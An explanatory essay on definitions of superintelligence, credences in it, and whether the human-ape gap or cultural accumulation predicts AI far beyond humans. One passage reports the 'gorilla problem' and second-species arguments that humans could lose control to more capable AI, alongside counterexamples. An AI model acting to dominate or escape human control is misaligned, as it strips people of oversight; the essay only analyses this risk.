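# How Likely Is AI Vastly More Capable Than Humans?

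## What counts as vastly more capable than humans, and what is a credence in it?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose cognitive ability is far above any human's. Computers have outplayed every human at chess for decades, and the large AI models of the 2020s do many kinds of mental work better than most people while failing at others, but nobody has built a machine that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. Some researchers expect AI to end up as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, perhaps soon after it reaches the human level. Others think the comparison makes no sense, or that it makes sense but the outcome is unlikely.

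People on both sides often state their view as a probability. Two people who give figures of 5 percent and 90 percent may disagree less than it appears, because they may be estimating different events. One may mean a machine that outperforms an average office worker, and the other a machine that outperforms the whole of science. The word "probability" also needs care, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency.

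### Definitions of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this definition. "AI vastly more capable than humans" means the same thing. The definition requires a large margin over humans across a wide range of domains, but doesn't put a number on either. It concerns only performance, so a system could qualify without being conscious or thinking as humans do.

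*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms he says such an intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when someone adds members or organises them better. Bostrom requires it to vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot in practice do at all, much as humans can do tasks that are beyond other animals.

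These forms suit different work. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. But Bostrom holds that each form could eventually create the others, so all of them could ultimately do the same things, even though they differ in what they can do directly. This is a substantial claim because a fast mind of ordinary quality would first have to discover how to make a better one.

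*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes replacing vague terms with a scale that rates AI systems by performance and generality. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) Performance is a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" general system reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th. The ratings depend on whether a system can do the work, even if it isn't on the market.

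The top level, "Superhuman", is for systems that outperform 100 percent of humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints a version of the scale that lists the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as narrow systems at this level. It labels the general category at the same level "Artificial Superintelligence" and marks it as not yet achieved.

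A percentile cannot go above 100, so the scale cannot show whether a machine is vastly better than humans. A machine that slightly outperforms the world's best performer on each task gets the same rating as one that is a thousand times better. The scale also treats breadth coarsely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, relays an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that Morris and colleagues sort systems into "narrow" and "general" with nothing in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades of generality.

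A numerical margin does appear in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting group's model of how AI might progress. Three of its milestones matter here:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over AI research completely. Its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing directions and learning from experiments, matches that of the top human researcher. It need not be good at anything else.
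- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. As a rough test, it could fully automate 95 percent of remote-work jobs in the United States, given three months of preparation and the resources of a large technology company.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) stands above the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

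The group measures the gap in standard deviations. Imagine drawing endlessly many people from whatever process produced the relevant population, find the AI's percentile among them, and convert that percentile into a distance *s* from the median on a bell curve. The condition for ASI is then

*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)].

Suppose the best human is one in a million, about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. The AI must then be another 9.5 above that, at 14.25, which on a bell curve corresponds to a person rarer than one in 10<sup>45</sup>, so no population will ever contain one. The definition is exact, but applying it requires guessing what performance at 14 standard deviations would look like and whether the bell curve is still meaningful that far out. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a cruder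 definition among those it collects, in which AI is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. That gap is larger than the one between a chimpanzee and a human.

### More capable, or only cheaper

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks a slightly different question. It starts from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks how likely AI is to go on to become "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper" than humans. Either could happen without the other. For example, a program that reads X-rays exactly as well as an average radiologist for a thousandth of the price is vastly cheaper but no more capable. AI could also be vastly more capable but expensive, as with a system that could work out a cure no human team would ever find, at a cost of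 ten billion dollars a run.

The "cheaper" half of the AI Impacts question might well come true without the "more capable" half. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that pace, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the AI got no smarter. A researcher who expects AI ability to stall could therefore still give a high answer to the question. Because "A or B" is never less probable than "A" alone, a consistent respondent's probability for vastly more capable AI can be no higher than their answer, and it could be much lower.

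### A typical person, the best experts, or all of humanity

Much of the remaining confusion comes from not saying which humans AI is being compared with. The lowest bar is a typical person. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey defined HLMI more weakly than AI Impacts does, as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, and Genewein and colleagues use the median human on most cognitive tasks. The typical-human bar is lower than it sounds, because a typical person who has never trained as a surgeon or a translator can hardly do those jobs at all. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing machines only with people who have the relevant skill.

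Comparison with the best expert in each field is much more demanding. No single human is at once the best oncologist, the best tax lawyer and the best number theorist, so a machine that only matched the best expert in each field would already outdo every individual through breadth alone. TED-AI is at this level, and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, uses "AGI" for exactly this level. Genewein and colleagues place a system of human-expert ability across a broad set of tasks between AGI and superintelligence. The same machine could therefore count as AGI in one forecast and as well past it in another.

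The highest bar is humanity as a whole, with its institutions and tools. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human or collection of humans can. Taken literally, this bar rises as humans improve their tools. Genewein and colleagues note that humans could in theory match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. To rule this out, they compare ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The ASI must reliably beat this group on virtually all tasks, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a group is on the scale of an entire specialised research field, but still smaller than humanity as a whole.

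Bostrom's wording best fits the middle comparison, which is with the best human experts. A mind that outperformed only typical people would not exceed human cognitive performance, and his definition does not require it to outperform all of humanity working together. Superintelligence in the ordinary sense is therefore AI far better than the best human experts in virtually every field. TED-AI falls short of this standard because it only has to match those experts.

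The chess engine Stockfish shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It beats a typical player, the world champion, and any committee of grandmasters, but it does not beat humans who can use all of humanity's tools, since those tools include Stockfish. It fails every definition of superintelligence because it can only play chess.

A large company is harder to classify. It can design an airliner, which no individual could do in a lifetime, and it far outperforms the best single expert on work that can be divided into parts. On work that can't be divided, such as a proof that depends on one idea, it does about as well as its best employee. *Superintelligence 5* points out that companies are also slow compared with the people in them. People who say that corporations are already superintelligences are comparing them with individuals on divisible tasks. A company can't outperform humanity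 as a whole, because it is a small part of humanity.

A million copies of one good engineer, running as software at 100 times human speed, would do 100 million engineer-years of work per calendar year, though no copy would be cleverer than the original. If the group of experts that Genewein and colleagues imagine has 30,000 members, its ten years come to 300,000 expert-years, and the copies would supply that much labour in a little over a day. The copies would start with one person's knowledge but could broaden it largely by taking time to study. Ten years of medical study would take a copy about five weeks, at least for the parts that need only reading and thought.

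Numbers and speed may not supply quality. If some important problems need an idea that no good engineer would reach in any amount of time, the million copies fail at those problems, and whether one calls them superintelligent depends on how common one thinks such problems are. Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, so the collective counts under their definition if it performs well enough. This case also blurs the line between the two halves of the AI Impacts wording, because low cost becomes a kind of capability once engineers of ordinary quality are cheap enough to run by the million.

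### What a credence is

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti linked these numbers to betting. For example, someone with a credence of 0.3 that superintelligence will ever exist would consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does and nothing otherwise. They would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. A credence of 0.3 is equivalent to odds of 7 to 3 against.

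The bet is an idealisation for this claim, because nobody can ever settle a bet that such AI will never exist, and a dollar might be worth very little, or a great deal, in a world with superintelligence. The bet still gives the number a meaning. A credence of 0.3 is the confidence a person would have in drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of 100 balls are red.

Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 0.6 to "superintelligence will exist by 2100" and also 0.6 to "it will not" breaks those rules. They should be willing to pay $1.20 for two tickets of which exactly one will pay out $1, so they lose 20 cents whatever happens. Coherence also requires that a person's credence in "by 2050" not exceed their credence in "ever", because every future with superintelligence by 2050 is a future with superintelligence. But one person can hold a coherent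 credence of 0.001 and another a coherent 0.999, and the rules of probability alone can't show which of them has read the evidence better.

A conditional credence is the credence a person gives to one claim on the assumption that another is true. It equals the credence that both are true divided by the credence in the assumption. The parties to the corresponding bet call it off and return the stakes if the assumption turns out false.

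A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the claims to which she gives a credence of 70 percent come true, and similarly at other levels. Checking this requires many resolved claims. A single forecast of superintelligence cannot be well or badly calibrated by itself. At most, a forecaster's record on other questions is a reason for or against trusting her on this one.

### Ever, by a date, or within so many years

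A question about superintelligence can concern whether it ever arrives, whether it arrives by a certain date, or whether it arrives within so many years of human-level AI. The answers can differ, as Müller and Bostrom's survey shows. They asked respondents for the years by which the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and offered a box marked "never". About one in six ticked "never" at the 90 percent line, which meant only that their credence in HLMI ever arriving stayed below 90 percent, not that they predicted it would never come. Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so the dates were conditional on there being no great catastrophe.

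The question about superintelligence took a different form. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then estimate how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 2 years and within 30 years. A person who thinks human-level AI is almost impossible can answer "95 percent" to this without contradiction. The answer also depends on what counts as human-level AI. If it means parity with a typical person, the gap to superintelligence is larger than if it means parity with the best experts, so predicting superintelligence within the same number of years is a bolder forecast.

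Suppose someone imagines 100 equally likely futures. In 10 of them, neither human-level AI nor superintelligence ever arrives. Human-level AI arrives in the other 90. Superintelligence eventually follows in 72 of those, including 54 in which it follows within 30 years. Superintelligence exists by 2050 in 30 of the 100 futures. In 36 futures, human-level AI arrives but superintelligence does not follow within 30 years. In 27 of those 36, AI still becomes vastly cheaper than human labour in that time. This person then answers as follows.

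| Question | Futures that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will superintelligence ever exist? | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Will it exist by 2050? | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| If human-level AI arrives, will superintelligence follow within 30 years? | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| If human-level AI arrives, will AI be vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper within 30 years? | 81 of 90 | 90% |

The person's answers range from 30 to 90 percent, though her views haven't changed. The answers also constrain one another. Human-level AI has not yet arrived, so in any future with superintelligence by 2050, superintelligence follows human-level AI by less than 30 years. The 30 futures with superintelligence by 2050 must therefore be among the 54 in which it follows within 30 years, and an answer of 60 percent for "by 2050" would have made her answers incoherent. Her 60 percent is conditional on human-level AI arriving. The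 probability that human-level AI arrives and superintelligence follows within 30 years is 54 percent, because it is a share of all 100 futures, including the 10 without human-level AI.

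## What does the gap between humans and other apes suggest about AI?

Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so a credence in one has to rest on indirect evidence. One large jump in mental ability has certainly happened, though, and it separates humans from the other apes. The species-gap argument treats that jump as a precedent for AI. It has four premises and a conclusion:

- Human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly in size and design.
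- The difference arose within a few million years, a short time by the standards of evolution.
- The difference in what the two species can do is vast. Humans do physics, build cities and decide how much forest the chimpanzees keep.
- Nothing marks the human level as a maximum.
- Therefore a further modest difference, this time between humans and machines, could again have vast effects.

### From a drawing to an argument

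The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of this argument in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that people usually picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal only with human minds. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and nothing marked on the rest. He based the spacing on brain design. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both of theirs. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

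The line has no units, so both men could be right. If it measures brain anatomy, Einstein is next to the village idiot, but if it measures contributions to physics, the village idiot is next to the chimpanzee and Einstein is far from both. The drawing also can't show whether any mind could occupy the empty stretch. Yudkowsky thought one could, because the human brain is badly suited to intellectual work. It has trillions of synapses, yet people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

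In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what the fossil record implies about how hard it is to improve a mind. If each improvement were much harder than the last, the later steps of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, a much smaller-brained ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and the two steps together did not require a brain a hundred times larger. This counts against the idea that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

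His most original argument starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let an animal do the same thinking with less brain tissue, and extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would shrink the brain to save energy. Among human ancestors brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have kept improving survival and reproduction enough to outweigh the energy it used.

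These arguments are weaker evidence about science or engineering than they appear. Evolution selects for intelligence only through its effect on reproduction, and Yudkowsky concedes that a tiny mental advantage can become a large reproductive one when mates prefer the cleverest suitor. He also concedes that selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over time, in which case improvement could have kept a steady pace even while becoming harder. He replies that stronger selection would mainly imply that a great deal of selection had produced a huge cognitive gap between humans and chimpanzees. This reply protects his claim that improvement didn't get harder, but it partly gives up the premise that the difference between the species is modest.

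Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offered a reason to think that the human level of intelligence isn't special. Humans founded a technological civilisation because they were the first species able to, so they may be close to the least intelligent species that could have done it. It would then be an odd coincidence if the ceiling on intelligence were exactly at the human level, though it might still be only a little higher.

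Others have used the comparison with apes to argue about whether humans would keep power over AI. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell coined the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside substantially more intelligent machines. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) notes that about 10 million years ago the ancestors of gorillas happened to give rise to the human lineage, which led to the gorillas' marginalisation. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lays out a formal version of the argument. (An "x-risk", or existential risk, is a threat of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) It holds that humans control the world because they are more cognitively capable than other animals, that they will lose control to any "species" with superior abilities, and that AI will be such a species. The page quotes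 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who likes the comparison but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

### Possibility, payoff and dominance

These authors draw three different conclusions from the apes, and the conclusions need different premises.

The most modest claim is that ability above the human level is possible. It requires only that the human brain is not the upper limit, and the comparison with chimpanzees adds little support for that. The brain evolved on a tight energy budget, for purposes that did not include mathematics, which would be a reason to expect room for improvement even if no other apes had survived. How much room there is depends on the task and has to be measured.

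A much stronger conclusion is that small cognitive gains bring large practical gains. This assumes that human and ape brains differ modestly, that their achievements differ vastly, and that the difference in brains caused the difference in achievements. The usual statement of the argument leaves out the third assumption, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich would dispute. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he holds that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. Even if brains did cause the gap, the conclusion applies to AI only if the same relationship continues above the human level.

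The short time evolution took to get from apes to humans also suggests that the step was not very hard to find, so AI developers might find the next one. CARTA's *How Humans and Apes Are Different, and Why It Matters*, an essay from a research centre on human origins, dates the human split from the other African apes to 7 to 10 million years ago. At 25 years a generation, seven million years is 280,000 generations. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene which raises fitness by 3 percent needs 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. About 320 such genes could have spread one after another, and many more could have spread at the same time. An engineering team could make as many improvements.

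The conclusion that the more able species dominates depends on humans having achieved vastly more than other apes, and on brains being the cause, but not on how much their brains differ. It also requires that the two parties compete and that the abler one acts on its own behalf. AI Impacts lists counterexamples, such as a calculator, which is better than everyone at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone. According to AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but don't wipe them out, and most colonised countries have eventually become independent.

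An estimate of how likely superintelligence is can ignore dominance, because a machine could far outperform the best experts in every field and still control nothing. The possibility of greater than human ability matters, but it shows only that the probability is above zero. The argument therefore rests mostly on the claim about small gains. If that claim is true, superintelligence may be only a short step beyond human-level AI.

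### How different are the brains?

The size of the step from ape to human depends on what one measures. The primatologist Frans de Waal writes in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* that the human brain weighs 1.35 kilograms. Yudkowsky estimates that it is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, while the writer Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, estimates roughly three times. Brain mass can't fully explain human intelligence, since an elephant's brain weighs 4 kilograms and a sperm whale's weighs 8.

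The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made a better comparison possible by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei. An elephant has 257 billion neurons, about three times as many as a human, but most of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. In the cerebral cortex, where much of reasoning and planning takes place, her counts and estimates give humans about 16 billion neurons, and elephants and chimpanzees about 6 billion each. Humans therefore have a little under three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. The layout of the brain has changed even less. De Waal relays a description of the human brain as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain", in which no region is disproportionately large.

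Species with larger brains tend to do better on cognitive tests. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reviews tests of self-control, in which an animal must suppress a habitual response. Apes, elephants and dolphins do best on these, and marmosets and rats do worst. Among primates, apes learn new rules faster than Old World monkeys such as macaques, which learn them faster than prosimians such as lemurs. The pattern has exceptions. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than modern humans, and crows, whose brains are tiny but densely packed with neurons, match monkeys and apes on many tasks.

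Cantlon and Piantadosi also propose a mechanism by which a small increase could have large effects. They think the main change was a general increase in how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time, whereas many researchers explain human uniqueness by a single new faculty, such as grammar or the ability to infer what others believe. Their simplest example is the sequence ABAB. An animal that can hold only three items in memory sees ABA and then BAB, and never sees that a pair has repeated. With room for four items, it can spot the repetition and apply it to new material. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also requires holding four items.

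They tested the idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. For very short sequences, there is generally no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Rules worth learning appear once memory extends beyond four or five items. An increase from three items to five would look minor on a memory test, but it could allow a learner to move from rote memorisation to learning grammar.

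The species do differ on simple tests of learning. In one task, the animal must pick the odd one out of three wooden objects to find food. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five took 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds took 96. People can also memorize more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons needed three to five years to memorize between 3,500 and 5,000.

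Such comparisons are rough, and de Waal warns that the results often depend on the testing method. His capuchin monkeys seemed bad at recognising faces until his team noticed that they failed only on days when a fidgety student ran the test. His favourite counterexample is Ayumu, a chimpanzee who could remember the positions of up to nine numerals flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, with 80 percent accuracy. Cantlon and Piantadosi give an account of this kind of test that is less flattering to chimpanzees. After practising for a year at 200 trials a week, the chimpanzees they describe scored 65 percent on six numerals, against 80 percent for humans. One memory test can't settle the comparison either way, but it does show that the human advantage is not uniform.

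Together, these figures make it harder to call the gap between humans and chimpanzees modest. Humans have about three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but a young child learns the odd-one-out rule in about a tenth as many trials. So a modest difference in tissue accompanies a large difference in learning, which may explain the vast difference in achievement. The species-gap argument needs a machine equivalent of the modest difference, and the obvious candidate is computing power. AI developers have tripled the size of their models many times, and no single tripling has had as large an effect as the step from ape to human. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves note that neural networks often improve smoothly with size, though some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

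Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, so he would not expect tripling the hardware to be enough to produce a similar jump in AI. He argues that organs can change size quickly under selection, so evolution would have produced humans much sooner if enlarging an ape's brain were sufficient. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute far more of the difference to raw capacity. If they are right, more computing power might be enough, whereas on Yudkowsky's view someone would first have to discover the better algorithms. We can infer little from cortical neuron counts about how hard that would be.

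There may be further thresholds above the human one, but the next increase in capacity might matter less than the last, because humans can already work around their limits, slowly, by writing. Adults struggle to understand "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", although it is grammatical, because it nests one clause inside another inside a third. Cantlon and Piantadosi infer that some patterns are too long or complex for any human to comprehend. A mind with a larger working memory could take them in at once. But a person with a pencil can work out that the senator laughed, and writing lets people handle structures far too large to hold in their heads. Symbols also help chimpanzees, which learn to compare one relation with another more easily if they have been trained with tokens for "same" and "different".

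### Other pairs of species

All of this evidence comes from one pair of species. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the most impressive returns to intelligence all come from *Homo sapiens*. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks at other animals of unequal intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees share territory with lions and leopards, which kill them fairly often. Chimpanzees don't reshape the landscape to suit themselves or control the future of leopards. AI Impacts similarly notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

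Big cats are a better test than beetles because they are in real conflict with chimpanzees, while elephants and beetles rarely want the same thing. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted roughly half a billion neurons in a lion's cortex. A chimpanzee has about twelve times as many, whereas a human has less than three times as many as a chimpanzee. If practical power rose steadily with cortical neurons, chimpanzees should easily control lions.

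The usual reply is that claws and muscle decide who wins, and extra intelligence adds little, until a species is intelligent enough to do something that changes the contest completely. Commenters on the post suggested what crossing this threshold might allow, including weapons better than any animal's natural ones, shelter and stored food, and large-scale cooperation with teaching across generations. On this view, chimpanzees and lions are both below the threshold, so the contest between them is no evidence about what happens above it.

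The reply explains the lions, but it changes the argument. In the original version, each increase in intelligence brings large rewards, while in the threshold version most increases bring little and one brought a great deal. AI could then repeat the human leap only if there is another threshold above the human level. Vinding doubts that there is one of comparable importance. He argues that going from no symbolic language to language, or from no cumulative technology to technology, is a step from zero to one, which can happen only once, and that later improvements make an existing ability better. One commenter suggested that the ability to copy oneself and never die might be the next threshold, and software already has something close to that. The post's author considers it an open question whether a further divide exists and sees no good reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that it does.

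Vinding's argument does not rule out a second threshold. Before language existed, no ape could have described what language would make possible, and humans may be equally unable to describe the next such ability. This is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't make a second threshold likely.

### The winners are doing the counting

The people who cite the human case are human, which may bias their reasoning in two ways. One bias concerns how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so they all see a history in which evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was.

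Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, illustrates the consequences with lockpickers. Many people each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes ten hours or more on average. Almost everyone fails. For the few who succeed, a lock that takes a hundred hours on average will have taken no longer than one that takes ten, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. They therefore can't tell from their times which lock was harder. But they can expect the hard locks to have taken a substantial part of the five hours, so a lock that opened within seconds was probably easy.

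The time since humans split from the other African apes is about a five-hundredth of the Earth's history. Yudkowsky concludes that this is too short for the step from ape to human to have been a very improbable one. Any such steps in evolution probably came much earlier, perhaps with the first self-replicating molecules or the first multicellular organisms. His argument supports the premise that the ape brain was not hard to improve.

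The other bias concerns how much intelligence achieves once it exists, which the lockpicker example doesn't address. Only a species with language and spare time can write about its own success. Neanderthals had large brains, fire, burials and hand-axes, but they left no writing. Even if large brains led to little in 99 lineages out of 100, the species discussing the question would belong to the hundredth. The human case therefore shows that a jump in intelligence can have vast effects, but it is poor evidence of how often such jumps do.

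### How far one case should move a credence

Suppose someone wants to know how often a jump in brainpower brings vast practical gains, and starts by treating every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next case will be a success. This probability is 1/2 before she considers any cases and 2/3 after one success in one case. But if she was bound to see a success, because only a species that had made such gains could ask the question, the case is no evidence about the frequency and she should stay at 1/2. Under these assumptions, the human precedent raises the probability by between 0 and about 17 percentage points.

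Chimpanzees' failure to dominate lions is evidence about why greater intelligence brought humans such large practical gains. Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses. On the first, greater intelligence brings vast practical gains at every level. On the second, it does so only after a species crosses a threshold. Both predict the gap between humans and chimpanzees, so that gap gives her no reason to favour either, and she might give each a credence of 0.5. The threshold hypothesis also predicts that chimpanzees won't dominate lions, while on the first hypothesis she might have given this a probability of only 1/4. Her odds then move to 4 to 1 in favour of a threshold, which leaves a credence of 0.2 that greater intelligence brings vast gains at every level.

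Let *p* be her credence, if the threshold hypothesis is true, that a second threshold lies above the human level and within AI's reach. Her credence that a further jump in intelligence would have vast effects is then

0.2 + 0.8 × *p*.

The result is 28 percent if *p* is 0.1, 60 percent if it is 0.5, and 92 percent if it is 0.9. The starting figures are only illustrative, and someone who found the lions less surprising would have a first term above 0.2. But with any similar figures, the result depends mostly on *p*, and comparing apes with one another provides almost no evidence about *p*. A better estimate requires knowing what the first threshold was. If it was a larger working memory, a machine with an even larger one might cross another threshold. If it was the ability to build on what earlier generations had learned, humans have already crossed it, and AI would have to gain its advantage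 by using that ability much better or in some other way.

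## Did culture, rather than brainpower, open that gap?

Many anthropologists and psychologists think the threshold that humans crossed was cultural accumulation, the build-up of knowledge and technique over generations by learning from others. On this account, people are powerful because each inherits the discoveries of millions of others, and a human who had to start from nothing wouldn't be very impressive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to at least 1714, when Bernard Mandeville attributed human achievements more to time and joint effort than to individual genius. If he was right, anyone who makes the species-gap argument is crediting individual brains with what whole societies did.

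### Henrich's feedback loop

Culture may also have shaped the brain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich describes a feedback loop. When a group knows how to cook, make spears and find water, a child who picks up these skills quickly is more likely to survive, so natural selection favours bigger brains and better social learning. Better learners then preserve more of what the group knows and add to it, which gives later generations more worth learning.

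The loop is hard to start. A large brain uses a lot of energy and is worth having only if there is plenty of know-how to learn, but a group needs large brains to build up that know-how. Henrich suggests living on the ground solved this problem for human ancestors. Their hands were free for tools, they came across tools others had left, and they formed larger groups for protection from predators, which gave them more companions to copy. Pair bonds gave children more relatives who could help feed them through a long childhood. Henrich admits this part of the story is speculative.

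The loop suggests another reading of the fossil record, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that improving a mind doesn't get much harder. If know-how was accumulating, each increase in brain size came when there was more to learn than before. Further increases could then have kept helping, even if they would soon have stopped helping without anything new to learn.

Henrich's best-known evidence comes from European explorers who died in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two Royal Navy ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families hunted seals and raised children. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the local Inuit how to dress and travel, and then completed the Northwest Passage.

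In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate it too, but they didn't prepare it in the local way, which probably protects people from an enzyme in the plant that destroys vitamin B1. Both men wasted away and died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

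These cases compare people who have the same kind of brain but differ in whether they have the right know-how. They are good evidence that a human brain isn't enough by itself, but no evidence that the brain hardly matters. Testing that would require comparing different brains with access to the same know-how. The explorers were also handicapped by their numbers, since more than a hundred sailors in one place would have strained hunting grounds that usually fed small bands.

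The timing of human history also supports the cultural explanation. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. People lived without either for more than 90 percent of their history, even though their brains were about as large as today's, so brain growth doesn't explain why they later built cities.

### The same tests for toddlers and apes

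For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Ten tasks tested physical reasoning, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger quantity, and six tested social skills, such as following someone's gaze. The children should have been ahead on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social ones if humans are specialists in learning from others.

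| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The averages fit the specialist account well. The psychologists Tomasello and Moll (2010) conclude that the difference between humans and apes can't be just a matter of "more cerebral horsepower". (Michael Tomasello was also one of the experimenters.)

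Although the children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, the children did better on four of the ten, worse on three and equally well on three. Three of the four tasks on which the children did better were about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case.

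Guessing also makes the physical scores look closer together than they should. Lucky guesses were possible on 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. On a task with two choices, someone who knows the answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise guesses will score 80 percent, and someone who knows it 20 percent of the time will score 60 percent, so a 40-point gap in knowledge becomes a 20-point gap in scores.

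Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains were still growing. By age six, children learn the odd-one-out rule in less than a twentieth of the trials that chimpanzees need. Supporters of the cultural account can reply that a six-year-old has had years of teaching, and the test of toddlers can't separate the effects of teaching from those of growth.

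Other species' results on the same battery make the comparison between toddlers and chimpanzees harder to interpret. *The lemur baseline* reports that three lemur species did as well as apes and monkeys on the social tasks, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. Either brain size has little to do with these skills or the tasks are too coarse to detect the difference. If the tasks are too coarse, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that they reason equally well about physical things.

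### The chimpanzee who beat the students

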